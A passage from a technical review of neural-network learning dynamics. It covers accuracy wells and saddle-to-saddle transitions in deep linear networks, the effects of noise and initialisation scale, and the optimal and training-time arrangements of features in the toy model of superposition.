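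In a wide two-matrix network with tiny random starting weights, a mode with target strength s has an average strength proportional to sinh(2st) early in training. For small t this is close to 2st, so the modes appear in the same proportions as in the target. Once this signal outgrows the random starting values, the network gives the same answers as the target matrix would. The exponential growth that aligns the directions before the loss falls then distorts these proportions. A mode with target strength 2 is at first twice as large as a mode with target strength 1, but by t = 2 it is 55 times as large. The strongest mode now dominates the network, and accuracy drops if this mode alone cannot tell the classes apart. Accuracy recovers when the weaker modes rise and the loss falls. Gusev and colleagues call this rise, drop and recovery an accuracy well.

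They prove an extreme case in which the network learns a random table assigning one of p output symbols to each of p input symbols. An output shared by n inputs gives a mode of strength √n. As the starting weights go to zero and the table and the hidden layer then grow, accuracy approaches 100% and later falls towards 0, while the loss stays at its starting value. The average network would still classify every input correctly, but random deviations grow along with the strongest modes and outweigh the small correct scores of the weaker ones, which causes the mistakes. Accuracy eventually returns to 100% if the number of hidden units exceeds about 63% of the number of symbols. When every output belongs to exactly one input, all modes are equally strong, and the accuracy of a two-matrix network doesn't drop.

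On the MNIST digits, Gusev and colleagues found the well in linear networks with two and three matrices and in networks with activation functions, but not in a linear network with one matrix. Larger starting weights made accuracy rise more steadily. The theory is incomplete for three or more matrices. It relies on a result by Jacot and colleagues that training leaves the first saddle along a single direction. The guarantee based on this result holds with a probability approaching one for three matrices, but for more than three the proven lower bound on that probability is only one half. Nobody has proved that the recovery occurs when networks with three or more matrices start from ordinary random weights.

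The well shows that learning can continue during a plateau in the loss. This does not contradict the saddle picture, because the weights stay close to the saddle at zero throughout. The classifier changes because it depends on the relative sizes of tiny outputs, which barely affect the squared error.

### Noise from small batches

Gradient flow uses all the data at every instant, whereas most training runs use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, investigated whether the resulting noise disturbs the sequence of saddles. They modelled training as gradient flow with random kicks, whose sizes and directions depend on the current weights. With aligned and balanced weights, white Gaussian inputs and fresh data at every step,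 each mode of a network with L matrices follows its own equation:

du = [L u^(2 − 2/L)(s − u) + c(u)] dt + √D(u) dB.

The first term in the brackets is the gradient-flow equation of the previous section, dB is a random kick, and c(u) is a drift that the noise itself produces. The strength of the noise is

D(u) = (λ/m) L² [2(s − u)² + σ²] u^(4 − 4/L),

where λ is the learning rate, m the number of examples in a batch and σ² the variance of random errors in the labels.

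Without label errors, D(u) equals 2λ/m times the square of the speed at which gradient flow moves the mode. The noise is therefore close to zero on the plateau, largest where the mode rises fastest, and zero again once u = s. With two matrices it peaks at half the mode's final strength, and with four at three fifths. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the noise can be used to predict when a network will finish learning a feature. The peak does come before the end of the rise, but the rise is already under way by then, so the peak cannot be used to predict the rise during the plateau.

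The printed formula for the drift c(u) cannot be right for two matrices, because it does not vanish when all the weights are zero. At that point the gradient is zero for every batch, so there is no noise to cause a drift. The location of the noise peak does not depend on c(u).

The experiments did not assume alignment or balance. In the standard set-up, Corlouer and colleagues trained networks of 12 × 12 matrices, most often two or four of them, on a target with modes of strength 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The networks started from small random weights and saw one example per step. Throughout training, they calculated the noise along each mode from the actual weights. The noise along a mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode, and its shape resembled the formula's. The peak's height was roughly proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, as predicted.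 The networks still learned the modes in order of strength, though more slowly than with plain gradient descent.

They also measured how far the assumptions were from holding. The terms that carry one mode's input into another mode's output stayed small for most of training, but a few peaked while the network was learning a mode, so the alignment assumption is least accurate during the transitions. The imbalance between layers hardly changed in absolute terms, much as gradient flow predicts, but it shrank relative to the size of the weights, mostly because the weights grew.

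The model is least accurate about timing. In one comparison, a simulation of the equation with random noise learned all the modes in 30 units of time, while real stochastic gradient descent took 200. The experiments support the model's account of the order of the modes and the shape of the noise, but the equation is not a reliable way to predict how long a plateau will last under small batches.

### How steps vanish when there are many modes

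The steps can disappear from the loss even when every mode still switches on abruptly. Martin and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, so that the mode strengths fill a continuous range. The activation rule stays the same: by time T ln(1/ρ), the network has learned the modes stronger than 1/(2T). Because there are no gaps between the strengths, the network learns modes continuously as this threshold falls through the range. The loss is proportional to the sum of the squared strengths still below the threshold, so it stays on a first plateau until the threshold reaches the strongest mode, then falls continuously. This continues until the network has learned every mode or run out of hidden units.

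This result depends on making the network infinitely large before letting the starting weights go to zero, as Martin and colleagues do. With a fixed number of distinct modes, the loss curve becomes a staircase again when the starting weights are sufficiently small, as in their simulations with 24 and 96 inputs. In a simulation with 500 inputs, they compared the loss with the smooth prediction using a ρ of 10⁻⁴⁰, far below any weight scale used in practice. A large linear network with closely spaced modes should therefore show a smooth loss curve, and one has to measure the modes separately to find the transitions.

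Crowding also slows the silent alignment. When there is a gap in strength below the k strongest modes, the network separates their directions from the rest exponentially fast. Without a gap, the proven bound on the error falls only in proportion to 1/t, because the modes to be separated grow at almost the same rate.

### How steps vanish when the starting weights are large

Large starting weights remove the plateau in a different way. In a two-matrix network with many hidden units, a and b are lists with one number for each unit, and u is the sum of the products of their entries. Taking one mode on its own, gradient flow gives

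du/dt = (|a|² + |b|²)(s − u),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists. Small weights make the first factor tiny, and the mode has to wait for it to grow. Large weights make it large from the start.

Suppose |a| = |b| = 10 and s = 1, and the entries of a and b are random but their products sum to zero, so u starts at zero. The factor is then 200, and u approaches 1 roughly as 1 − e^(−200t), with no plateau, while a and b each move by only about 0.05, or 0.5% of their length. In a wide network with large random weights, the factor is nearly the same for every mode, so all the modes rise together.

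Researchers call this the lazy regime. The hidden layer's features hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear approximation to itself around the starting weights. In the opposite regime, called rich or feature-learning, the weights change substantially and the learning curves are sigmoids. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics occur in the rich regime.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the learning equations exactly for a family of two-matrix networks that runs from one regime to the other. They assumed white inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. The family is defined by the condition

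W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = δI,

where I is the identity matrix and δ measures how much larger one layer is than the other. Gradient flow preserves this difference throughout training. Previous solutions for networks with several outputs had mostly required δ = 0, which restricts them to the rich regime. The new one gives the network's output and the similarities between its hidden representations at every moment, without requiring the weights to start out aligned.

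For a single aligned mode, the condition turns the learning equation into

du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²) (s − u).

With δ = 0 this is the logistic equation. When δ is much larger than 2s, the square root is almost constant, and the mode follows the exponential curve of a network with a single matrix. The table gives the half-rise times for modes of strength 2 and 1 when one of the two matrices starts at zero:

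| Imbalance δ | Half-rise, strength 2 | Half-rise, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.67 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

At an imbalance of 0.01, the stronger mode rises well before the weaker one. By an imbalance of 10, the two modes rise together and the steps have vanished.

The overall size of the weights is therefore not enough to determine the regime. Dominé and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks with small weights can still learn lazily if one layer is much larger than the other. In the equation for a single mode, the regime depends on how δ compares with 2s, so the same starting weights can be lazy for weak modes and rich for strong ones. Dominé and colleagues also show that LeCun initialisation, a common recipe for random starting weights, approaches the condition on the layers as the network becomes very wide.

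A network that starts in the lazy regime can leave it during training. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-matrix network with a single output, started from weights typical of the lazy regime. At every step they added a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to the label. These errors push the output weights back and forth, and because the steps are finite, each push also tends to shrink the input weights of the same hidden unit slightly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every hidden unit moves further from its starting weights than the lazy regime allows, and that this takes time inversely proportional to σ².

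Corlouer and colleagues, by contrast, found that noise left the sequence of modes intact. The results are compatible, since Corlouer and colleagues' networks started with small weights and were in the rich regime from the beginning. Label noise may thus help a network reach the regime where steps are possible. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not show whether a series of steps then appears, because it concerns a network with a single output, which has only one mode to learn.

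## Which arrangement of features is best in the toy model of superposition

In a deep linear network without weight decay, the best weights reproduce as many of the strongest modes as the hidden layer has room for. The toy model of superposition can store more features than its hidden layer has dimensions, and it can arrange them in many ways. The arrangement with the lowest loss depends on how sparse the features are, how important each one is and how wide the hidden layer is.

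### Benefit against interference

Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, with a random value between 0 and 1, and let I_i be the importance of feature i. The loss is

L = Σ_i I_i ⟨(x_i − x′_i)²⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over inputs. The network stores feature i along the vector W_i, a column of W, so its output for that feature is

x′_i = ReLU(|W_i|²x_i + Σ_(j≠i) (W_i·W_j)x_j + b_i).

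The first term recovers feature i, at the right size if W_i has length 1. The sum is the interference from the other active features, each of which contributes in proportion to its overlap W_i·W_j with feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best biases cancel the averages, and for independent features the loss becomes

L = v Σ_i I_i [(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(j≠i) (W_i·W_j)²],

where v = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature. Elhage and colleagues call the two forces in this formula feature benefit and interference. The first term falls as the network represents a feature at closer to full length, and the second rises with every overlap.

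Three equally important features in two dimensions show why overlaps never help a linear model. If the network stores two of them at right angles and drops the third, the terms in brackets add up to 1. If it instead arranges all three as an equilateral triangle, the best squared length is 2/3. The benefit terms then add up to 1/3 and the six overlap terms to 2/3, for the same total of 1. If one feature is even slightly less important than the others, dropping it gives a lower loss than the triangle. A linear model keeps the m most important features, which are the top principal components of the data once importance is taken into account. Sparsity affects only the factor v, which multiplies the whole loss, so it cannot change which arrangement is best.

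With the ReLU, the triangle does much better. If the three vectors have length 1, each pair has an overlap of −1/2. When the biases are zero and only one feature is active, with value x, the other two outputs are −x/2 before the ReLU, which sets them to the correct value, zero. The network therefore reconstructs every input with one active feature perfectly and makes errors only when two or more are active.

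Elhage and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the loss according to the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ.

When features are very sparse, the first two terms dominate. L₀, the loss on an empty input, penalises only positive biases. L₁, the loss with one active feature, does not penalise negative overlaps. Positive overlaps increase L₁, but a negative bias can remove the effect of small ones because the ReLU then sets outputs below a threshold to zero. The same bias also lowers the output of the active feature, so the vectors must be longer to compensate.

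In m dimensions, at most 2m vectors can avoid all positive overlaps, and 2m vectors can do so only if they form m opposite pairs at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than two features per dimension therefore always has some positive overlap between features.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features share a single dimension and W consists of two numbers. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Elhage and colleagues compare three arrangements: W = (1, 0) drops the second feature, W = (0, 1) drops the first, and W = (1, −1) stores both in opposite directions.

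If the network drops the second feature, it reconstructs the first perfectly. Its best guess for the second is the average value p/2, which it can output as a bias. The remaining error is the feature's variance, so the loss is

I(p/3 − p²/4).

If the network stores both features and has zero biases, it makes no error unless both are active, which happens with probability p². The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The larger value comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as zero, so both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, which gives a loss of

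p²(1 + I)/6.

For small p, the cost of dropping a feature is proportional to p, while the cost of superposition is proportional to p², so superposition wins when features are sparse enough. Setting the two losses equal gives the crossing point

p = 4I/(2 + 5I)

for I up to 1. If the second feature is the more important one, the network should consider dropping the first instead, and the crossing is at p = 4/(5 + 2I). The crossing is at p = 4/7, or about 0.57, when the features are equally important. It falls to 0.44 when one is twice as important as the other, and to 0.16 when the ratio is ten to one. A network thus has more reason to share a dimension between features of similar importance.

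At the crossing, the lowest loss switches from one curve to the other, so the best arrangement jumps between the weights (1, −1) and (1, 0). The lowest loss is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly. For I = 1, the slope falls from 8/21 ≈ 0.38 just below p = 4/7 to 1/21 ≈ 0.05 just above it. Under Ehrenfest's definition, such a kink in the lowest achievable loss makes the transition first-order.

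Elhage and colleagues checked this calculation with trained networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of activity from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. The resulting diagram has the same three regions as the theoretical one, in which the second feature is missing, shares the dimension or occupies it alone. In the formulas above, the three regions meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7. The trained diagram is blurry near this point, where the three arrangements have similar losses and averaging over runs can mix them.

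### When the weights can take any value

The comparison so far covers only three fixed choices of W, and the true optimum could lie between them. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, calculated the exact loss for every choice of weights in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. His calculation covers two features in one dimension and leaves out the biases. The best weights often only resemble one of the three arrangements, and over part of the range they change gradually with sparsity. McGrath used this gradual change to explain the blurry region.

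He found another arrangement, in which both weights have the same sign and a magnitude of about 0.7. The network then outputs the same number for both features, so the output doesn't indicate which one was active. This arrangement is best when both features are important and often active. The switch between it and the opposite pair appears to be a jump.

The best weights can change both gradually and abruptly as p varies. For I = 0.3, minimising the loss without biases over all weights gives a jump at p ≈ 0.47. As p falls past this value, the best second weight switches from having the same sign as the first and about a fifth of its size to having the opposite sign and about three quarters of its size. The second weight then gradually approaches the size of the first as p falls further. The jump therefore occurs even when the comparison isn't restricted to three fixed arrangements, although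 the weights on either side of it differ from (1, 0) and (1, −1).

Biases also shift the boundary. When both features are active, the opposite pair gives outputs that are too low, and a small positive bias corrects part of this error. With fitted biases, superposition would remain better than dropping a feature until p is slightly above the value the formula gives.

### Shapes and fractions

With more features and more dimensions there are more ways to share. The fraction of a dimension that feature i has to itself, which Elhage and colleagues call its dimensionality, is

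D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has half a dimension. In a regular pentagon, the squared overlaps add up to 5/2 and each feature has 2/5.

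They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The average number of dimensions per feature did not fall steadily as the features became sparser. It lingered at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2. Most of the fractions at which single features clustered correspond to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Positive overlaps |
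|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | None |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | None |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Between neighbours |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Between neighbours |

The antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. The last column helps explain why the average plateaued at 1/2. Opposite pairs store as many features as possible without positive overlaps, so storing more introduces these overlaps as a new source of loss.

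The same shapes appear in the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues showed that if the stored vectors all have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising L₁ is a problem of the same type with an unusual repulsive force. Some solutions consist of smaller shapes at right angles to each other. For example, five points in three dimensions form a triangle with one point above it and one below. In the trained networks, the features in the triangle had dimensionality 2/3 and those in the opposite pair had 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5, because the triangle and the pair do not interfere with each other.

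In an efficient arrangement, the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, a theorist at Berkeley, explained why in another of the published comments. When the vectors are spread evenly over all directions, a feature's dimensionality equals its leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra, and leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix. One feature's dimensionality can then increase only if that of others decreases.

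### How a pentagon stretches and then breaks

When features are unequal, the regular shapes distort before they change into other shapes. In the experiment where a pentagon becomes two opposite pairs, all five features started out active 5% of the time. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four vectors moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. The pentagon deformed gradually until the two pairs replaced it. The dimensionalities add up to 2 both before the change, as five shares of 2/5, and after it, as four shares of 1/2.

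The pentagon stops being the best arrangement once the fifth feature is rare enough. Dropping that feature adds loss only when it is active, so the added loss shrinks in proportion to its frequency. Keeping it adds loss whenever one of the other four is active, because neighbouring vectors in a pentagon overlap positively, while vectors arranged in opposite pairs do not. Stretching the pentagon reduces this loss but cannot remove it, since five vectors in two dimensions must have a positive overlap somewhere.

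The best arrangement in these small models can change gradually or abruptly, depending on the structure of the data. Elhage and colleagues saw a gradual change with six features in three pairs, where the two features in a pair are always active together. When the features are sparse, the best arrangement is a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became denser, partners moved closer together until each pair shared a single direction, which is the solution that principal component analysis would give.

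### Increasing and diminishing returns

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a general argument for when a feature's dimensionality should jump. The paper treats dimensionality, which it calls capacity, as a limited resource. Each feature can have between 0 and 1 units, the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and the best allocation depends on how much the loss falls as each feature gets more capacity.

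Under diminishing returns, each further increment of capacity given to a feature lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would then lower the loss equally for every partly represented feature, and a feature's share grows gradually as it becomes more important. Under increasing returns, moving capacity from a partly represented feature to another would lower the loss, so every feature gets a capacity of exactly 0 or 1, and a small change in importance can switch a feature between the two.

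They worked this out in a model that can be solved exactly. The target is the sum of v_i x_i² over all features, where v_i plays the part of importance, and a network with fewer neurons than features has to approximate it with squared activations. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_(i≠j) (W_i·W_j)².

The benefit and interference terms appear here again, but their relative weight now depends on the kurtosis k, the average of x⁴. k is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it, so sparsity gives the benefit term more weight relative to interference.

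If k is 3 or less, returns never diminish, and the network fully represents the most important features and ignores the rest. If k is above 3, the best capacity is

C_i = ((k − 1)v_i/λ − 2)/(k − 3),

cut off below 0 and above 1, where λ is a threshold set by the total capacity available. For k = 11, a feature has no capacity while v_i is below 0.2λ, and its share then rises in a straight line until it has a full dimension at v_i = λ. A feature that equals plus or minus a fixed amount when it is active has a kurtosis of 1/p. For such features, the border between jumping and sharing is at p = 1/3.

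This gradual sharing is possible only if features can receive any amount of capacity. In the quadratic model they can, because the best arrangement is one large block in which all the partly represented features overlap. The ReLU model tends to form small blocks such as pairs and pentagons, and Scherlis and colleagues point out that an efficient block must take up a whole number of dimensions. A feature's capacity therefore cannot always increase slightly without breaking up the block. The activation function thus affects whether a transition is gradual. When Sachan replicated Elhage and colleagues' two-feature diagram, it looked quite different with other activation functions.

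### Ten thousand features

Theories of large versions of the toy model had generally assumed that every feature gets a vector. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) tested this assumption in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They trained networks with hidden layers of various widths m on n = 10,000 equally important features, with an average of E = 50 active in each input. Active features took values between 0 and 2, and every vector started with length 1.

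In narrow networks, the features split into two groups. Some ended training with vectors whose lengths were close to 1, while the vectors of the others shrank almost to nothing, although all the features were statistically identical. As the width increased, the first group grew until it contained every feature. To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use

r = (Σ_i |W_i|²)² / Σ_i |W_i|⁴,

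which equals k if k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. Their order parameter is the fraction r/n. It is below 1 in the partial-representation phase, rises with the width and reaches 1 without a jump at a critical width m*. Both phases involve superposition, since r was larger than m at every width they tested.

The same competition as in the two-feature model explains the transition. An unrepresented feature adds its variance to the loss, whatever the network's width. A represented feature receives interference from the other active represented features, of which there are about Er/n. The average squared overlap among r unit vectors in m dimensions is at least (r − m)/(m(r − 1)), which is close to 1/m when r is much larger than m. Guo and colleagues treat the sum of these overlaps as Gaussian noise with variance proportional to Er/(nm).

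Nearly all features are inactive at any moment, and the biases have to stop this noise from leaking through the ReLU. The theory puts the best threshold at about √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations of the noise, or 3.3 for these networks. Such a bias also distorts the outputs of active features, and slightly longer vectors can only partly correct the distortion. Adding up the costs for a represented fraction f = r/n gives, in the limit of many features and sparse inputs,

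L ≈ (2E/3n) [(m*/m)f² + 2(1 − f)], with m* = E ln(n/E).

The first term contains f² because each new feature both receives interference from every other feature and adds to theirs. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at f = m/m*. This value of f increases as the network gets wider, until it reaches 1 and every feature is represented.

At the best f, the loss is (2E/3n)(2 − m/m*) below m* and (2E/3n)(m*/m) above it. The two expressions have the same value and slope at m = m*, but the curvature jumps from zero to a positive number. The transition is therefore second-order in Ehrenfest's classification, whereas the switch between two features in one dimension was first-order.

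The loss follows different laws on the two sides. Far below the critical width it is close to 4E/(3n), so doubling the number of active features doubles the loss and widening the network hardly helps. Far above, it is close to

(2E²/(3mn)) ln(n/E).

Doubling the number of active features then nearly quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it. Liu and Gore had reported the same dependence on width for language models in earlier work with Ziming Liu.

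### How well the predictions held

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the formula gives a critical width of 265, but the trained networks that Guo and colleagues class as fully representing their features start at a width of 350. The researchers consider the formula reliable for how m* grows. Their experiments support this, because the critical points coincided when they varied E and divided each width by E ln(n/E). The formula's constant factor is less certain. In training, more variable activation strengths lowered the critical width, while the simple formula predicts that they should raise it.

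A fuller version of the theory, which Guo and colleagues minimised numerically, predicts this direction correctly and closely matches the measured r/n and loss across widths. The match is useful evidence about the optimum, because gradient descent could in principle have stopped at a worse arrangement. The theory slightly overestimates the loss of networks that represent every feature, because the interference in trained networks has fewer large positive values than a Gaussian distribution, so less of it passes the ReLU. This difference shrinks as n grows relative to m.

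Guo and colleagues found little sign of the growing fluctuations expected near a continuous transition. In a magnet, for example, the order parameter fluctuates increasingly strongly near the critical point. When they trained networks from ten random seeds at several widths, the spread of r/n grew only mildly just below the transition, and the relative spread of the loss had no peak there. They note that their measurements had limited resolution and that the transition is strictly sharp only in the limit where E and m are large but much smaller than n.

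The two groups of features suggest another explanation, which Guo and colleagues do not discuss. As a sealed vessel of water and steam heats up, the amount of water can shrink continuously to zero, while each part of the contents remains clearly either water or steam. *Continuous and discontinuous realizations of first-order phase transitions* (2026) classifies the continuous disappearance of a coexisting phase as one form of first-order transition. Partial representation looks similar, with the unrepresented features as the shrinking phase. Strong fluctuations are characteristic of critical points, where the difference between two phases fades away, so this kind of coexistence would not need to produce a peak.

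### Why size changes the kind of transition

The small and large models minimise the same loss, but the small one jumps while the large one changes continuously. This is partly because each feature is a larger share of the total in the small model. When a pentagon becomes two opposite pairs, the fraction of represented features falls from 1 to 0.8 at once. With 10,000 features, losing one changes the fraction by only 0.0001, so a long series of such changes looks continuous. Similarly, a deep linear network's loss curve becomes smooth when it has very many closely spaced modes.

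A large network could still jump, however, if all its features rearranged themselves at the same moment. In the networks with 400 features, the average dimensionality lingered at 1 and 1/2 because many small groups of features had taken up the same shape. In the larger networks, the number of features active at once prevents a collective jump. With two or three active, the interference depends on the exact angles between their vectors, and a network often cannot fit another feature without rebuilding the arrangement. With 50 active, the interference on any feature is a sum of many small overlaps. It depends mainly on the numbers of features and dimensions, and each added feature raises it slightly.

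The penalty for storing another feature therefore rises smoothly with the number already stored, so storing more features has diminishing returns. The loss has one minimum, which moves gradually as the width changes. In the two-feature model, by contrast, the loss can have minima separated by a ridge, and the lowest point switches from one to the other.

The continuous transition depends on the features having similar frequencies. Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which the i-th most frequent feature was active with a probability proportional to i^(−ε). Wider networks represented more features, adding them roughly from the most frequent to the rarest, and larger values of ε raised the critical width. For ε up to about 1, the feature vectors in narrow networks still fell into a long group and a short one. At ε = 2, the two groups merged even in narrow networks. Vector length then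 varied continuously with feature frequency, so there was no longer a boundary between represented and unrepresented features that widening the network could shift.

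## How the toy model of superposition moves between arrangements during training

Training can end in an arrangement that doesn't have the lowest loss. Even when gradient descent reaches the lowest-loss arrangement, it can first stay near worse ones for a while.

### Jumps in single features

Elhage and colleagues looked at training only briefly and reported two cases. In the first, they plotted the dimensionality of each feature over time in a network with many equally important and equally sparse features, all of which ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places, rather than drifting steadily towards ½. The loss dropped suddenly at these jumps, very slightly at the first and by more at the second.

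"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that the smooth loss curves of larger models may consist of many small jumps between arrangements. With hundreds of features, each jump would be too small to see in the total loss. The evidence is a single network, chosen as an illustration.

The second case had six features in three dimensions, divided into two sets of three whose members were always active together. The loss curve had distinct stages, each corresponding to one simple geometric change in the six vectors. The network first learned the solution that principal component analysis would give, then found a better one that uses the ReLU. The theory of linear networks suggests why. If the features are rarely active, the average of a set has ten times the variance of any difference between its members, so a linear network would learn the two averages long before it learned the differences within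 each set.

The vectors ended as an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Most runs seemed to move toward this shape, but not all by the same route. Midway through training, the vectors sometimes formed an antiprism and sometimes opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues presumed that this depended on which shape was nearer at that point.

### A loss that can be calculated exactly

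Chen and colleagues simplified the model until they could calculate the plateaus. They used two dimensions and, in the main experiments, six features. Exactly one feature is active in each input, and its value x is a random number between 0 and 1. This keeps only the L₁ term of the loss from the previous section. For c features the loss is

L = (1/c) Σ_i ∫₀¹ [(x − ReLU(|W_i|²x + b_i))² + Σ_(j≠i) ReLU((W_i·W_j)x + b_j)²] dx.

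The first term in the brackets is the error on the active feature, and the sum is the interference in the outputs for the other features. Every output is a straight line cut off at zero, so the integrals are easy. For example, if two vectors have a positive overlap o, and the bias b lies between −o and 0, the interference from one feature in the other's output contributes (o + b)³/(3o) to the sum. Other signs and sizes of o and b give similar formulas, so the complete loss is defined piecewise.

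The square, or 4-gon, is the simplest case. Four vectors of length 1 point in perpendicular or opposite directions, and their biases are zero. The network reconstructs these four features perfectly and outputs zero for the other two. When one of the missing features is active, the expected error is the average of x², which is 1/3. The loss is therefore (1/6)(2/3) = 2/18, or about 0.111.

In the hexagon, or 6-gon, the vectors have length 1.3205 and the biases are −0.6181. An active feature with value x produces the output 1.744x − 0.618, which is zero until x reaches 0.35 and slightly too large at x = 1. Its squared error, integrated over x from 0 to 1, is 0.0357. The two neighbouring vectors each have a dot product of 0.872 with the active one, so their outputs stay at zero until x reaches 0.71. Together they add 0.0125 to the loss. The other three outputs are always zero, so the total loss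 is 0.0482.

The biases make the hexagon worthwhile. With vectors of length 1 and no biases, the model would reconstruct the active feature exactly, but each of its two neighbours would add an error of 1/12. The total error of 0.167 would be higher than the error from leaving two features out.

### Why regular polygons are critical points

To prove that a regular polygon is a critical point, Chen and colleagues had to show that no small change in its lengths, angles or biases alters the loss to first order. Because the polygon is symmetric, widening any one angle has the same first-order effect on the loss as widening any other. The angles must add up to a full turn, so the effects of widening some and narrowing others cancel. All the vectors have the same length l and all the biases have the same value b, so the remaining conditions reduce to two polynomial equations in l and b.

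Chen and colleagues solved these equations by computer and found suitable solutions for polygons with five to eight corners. They treated the square separately. From nine to 203 corners, the equations have no suitable solution when the number of corners is not a multiple of 4. Solutions keep appearing for multiples of 4, and they conjecture that these polygons are critical points too.

A polygon remains a critical point when the data has more features than the polygon has corners. The extra features get zero vectors and negative biases, so their outputs are zero and stay zero under small changes. Each of them adds 1/(3c) to the loss. The losses for six and eight features follow from the published values:

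| Corners | Vector length | Bias | Loss, six features | Loss, eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.1111 | 0.1667 |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.0687 | 0.1349 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.0482 | 0.1195 |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | | 0.1145 |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | | 0.1155 |

Each corner added to the polygon lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the eighth raises it. With eight features in two dimensions, a heptagon that leaves out one feature therefore has a slightly lower loss than an octagon.

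The square is awkward to analyse. Its neighbouring vectors have zero overlap and its biases are zero, so the ReLUs are exactly at the point where they switch on. The slope of the loss is well defined there and equals zero, but the curvature depends on the direction of movement.

### Pluses and minuses

Training also passes through variants of these polygons, which Chen and colleagues label with plus and minus signs. A plus stands for a feature outside the polygon that has a zero vector and a positive bias. The model's output for that feature is the same for every input, and the loss is lowest when this output equals the feature's average value. With six features the average is 1/12, because each feature is active one time in six and averages ½ when active. Outputting the average instead of zero lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.007.

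A minus sign marks a corner of a square whose bias is so negative that the output never rises above zero. The network in effect ignores this feature, which adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. The 4⁺⁻, for example, is a square with one such corner and one constant guess outside it. Its loss is 3/18 − 1/144, or about 0.160.

For six features, the catalogue has 18 families: fifteen kinds of square, the pentagon with and without a plus, and the hexagon. Their losses range from 0.0482 to 1/3, which is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Chen and colleagues do not claim the list is complete.

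The size of the plus variants' advantage depends on the simplified data. Because some feature is always active, each feature's average value is as high as 1/12. In very sparse data, where most inputs are empty, the averages would be close to zero and guessing a constant would barely reduce the loss.

### What the training runs did

In the first set of experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 samples in batches of 20, with a learning rate of 0.005, for 4,500 passes through the data. Each run started at a 4-gon plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Several runs paused at losses well above 0.111, so the starting shape must have been worse than the standard square.

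In the second set, 400 runs started from weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior for 100 samples. These runs trained on 1,000 samples for 5,000 passes.

From both sets, Chen and colleagues compiled a list of four sequences of transitions. The labels show how many features the network represented at each plateau, how many it replaced by a constant guess, and how many were silent, with an output that was always zero:

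| Sequence | Represented | Constant | Silent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0.271 → 0.222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 → 2 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 → 0 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 |

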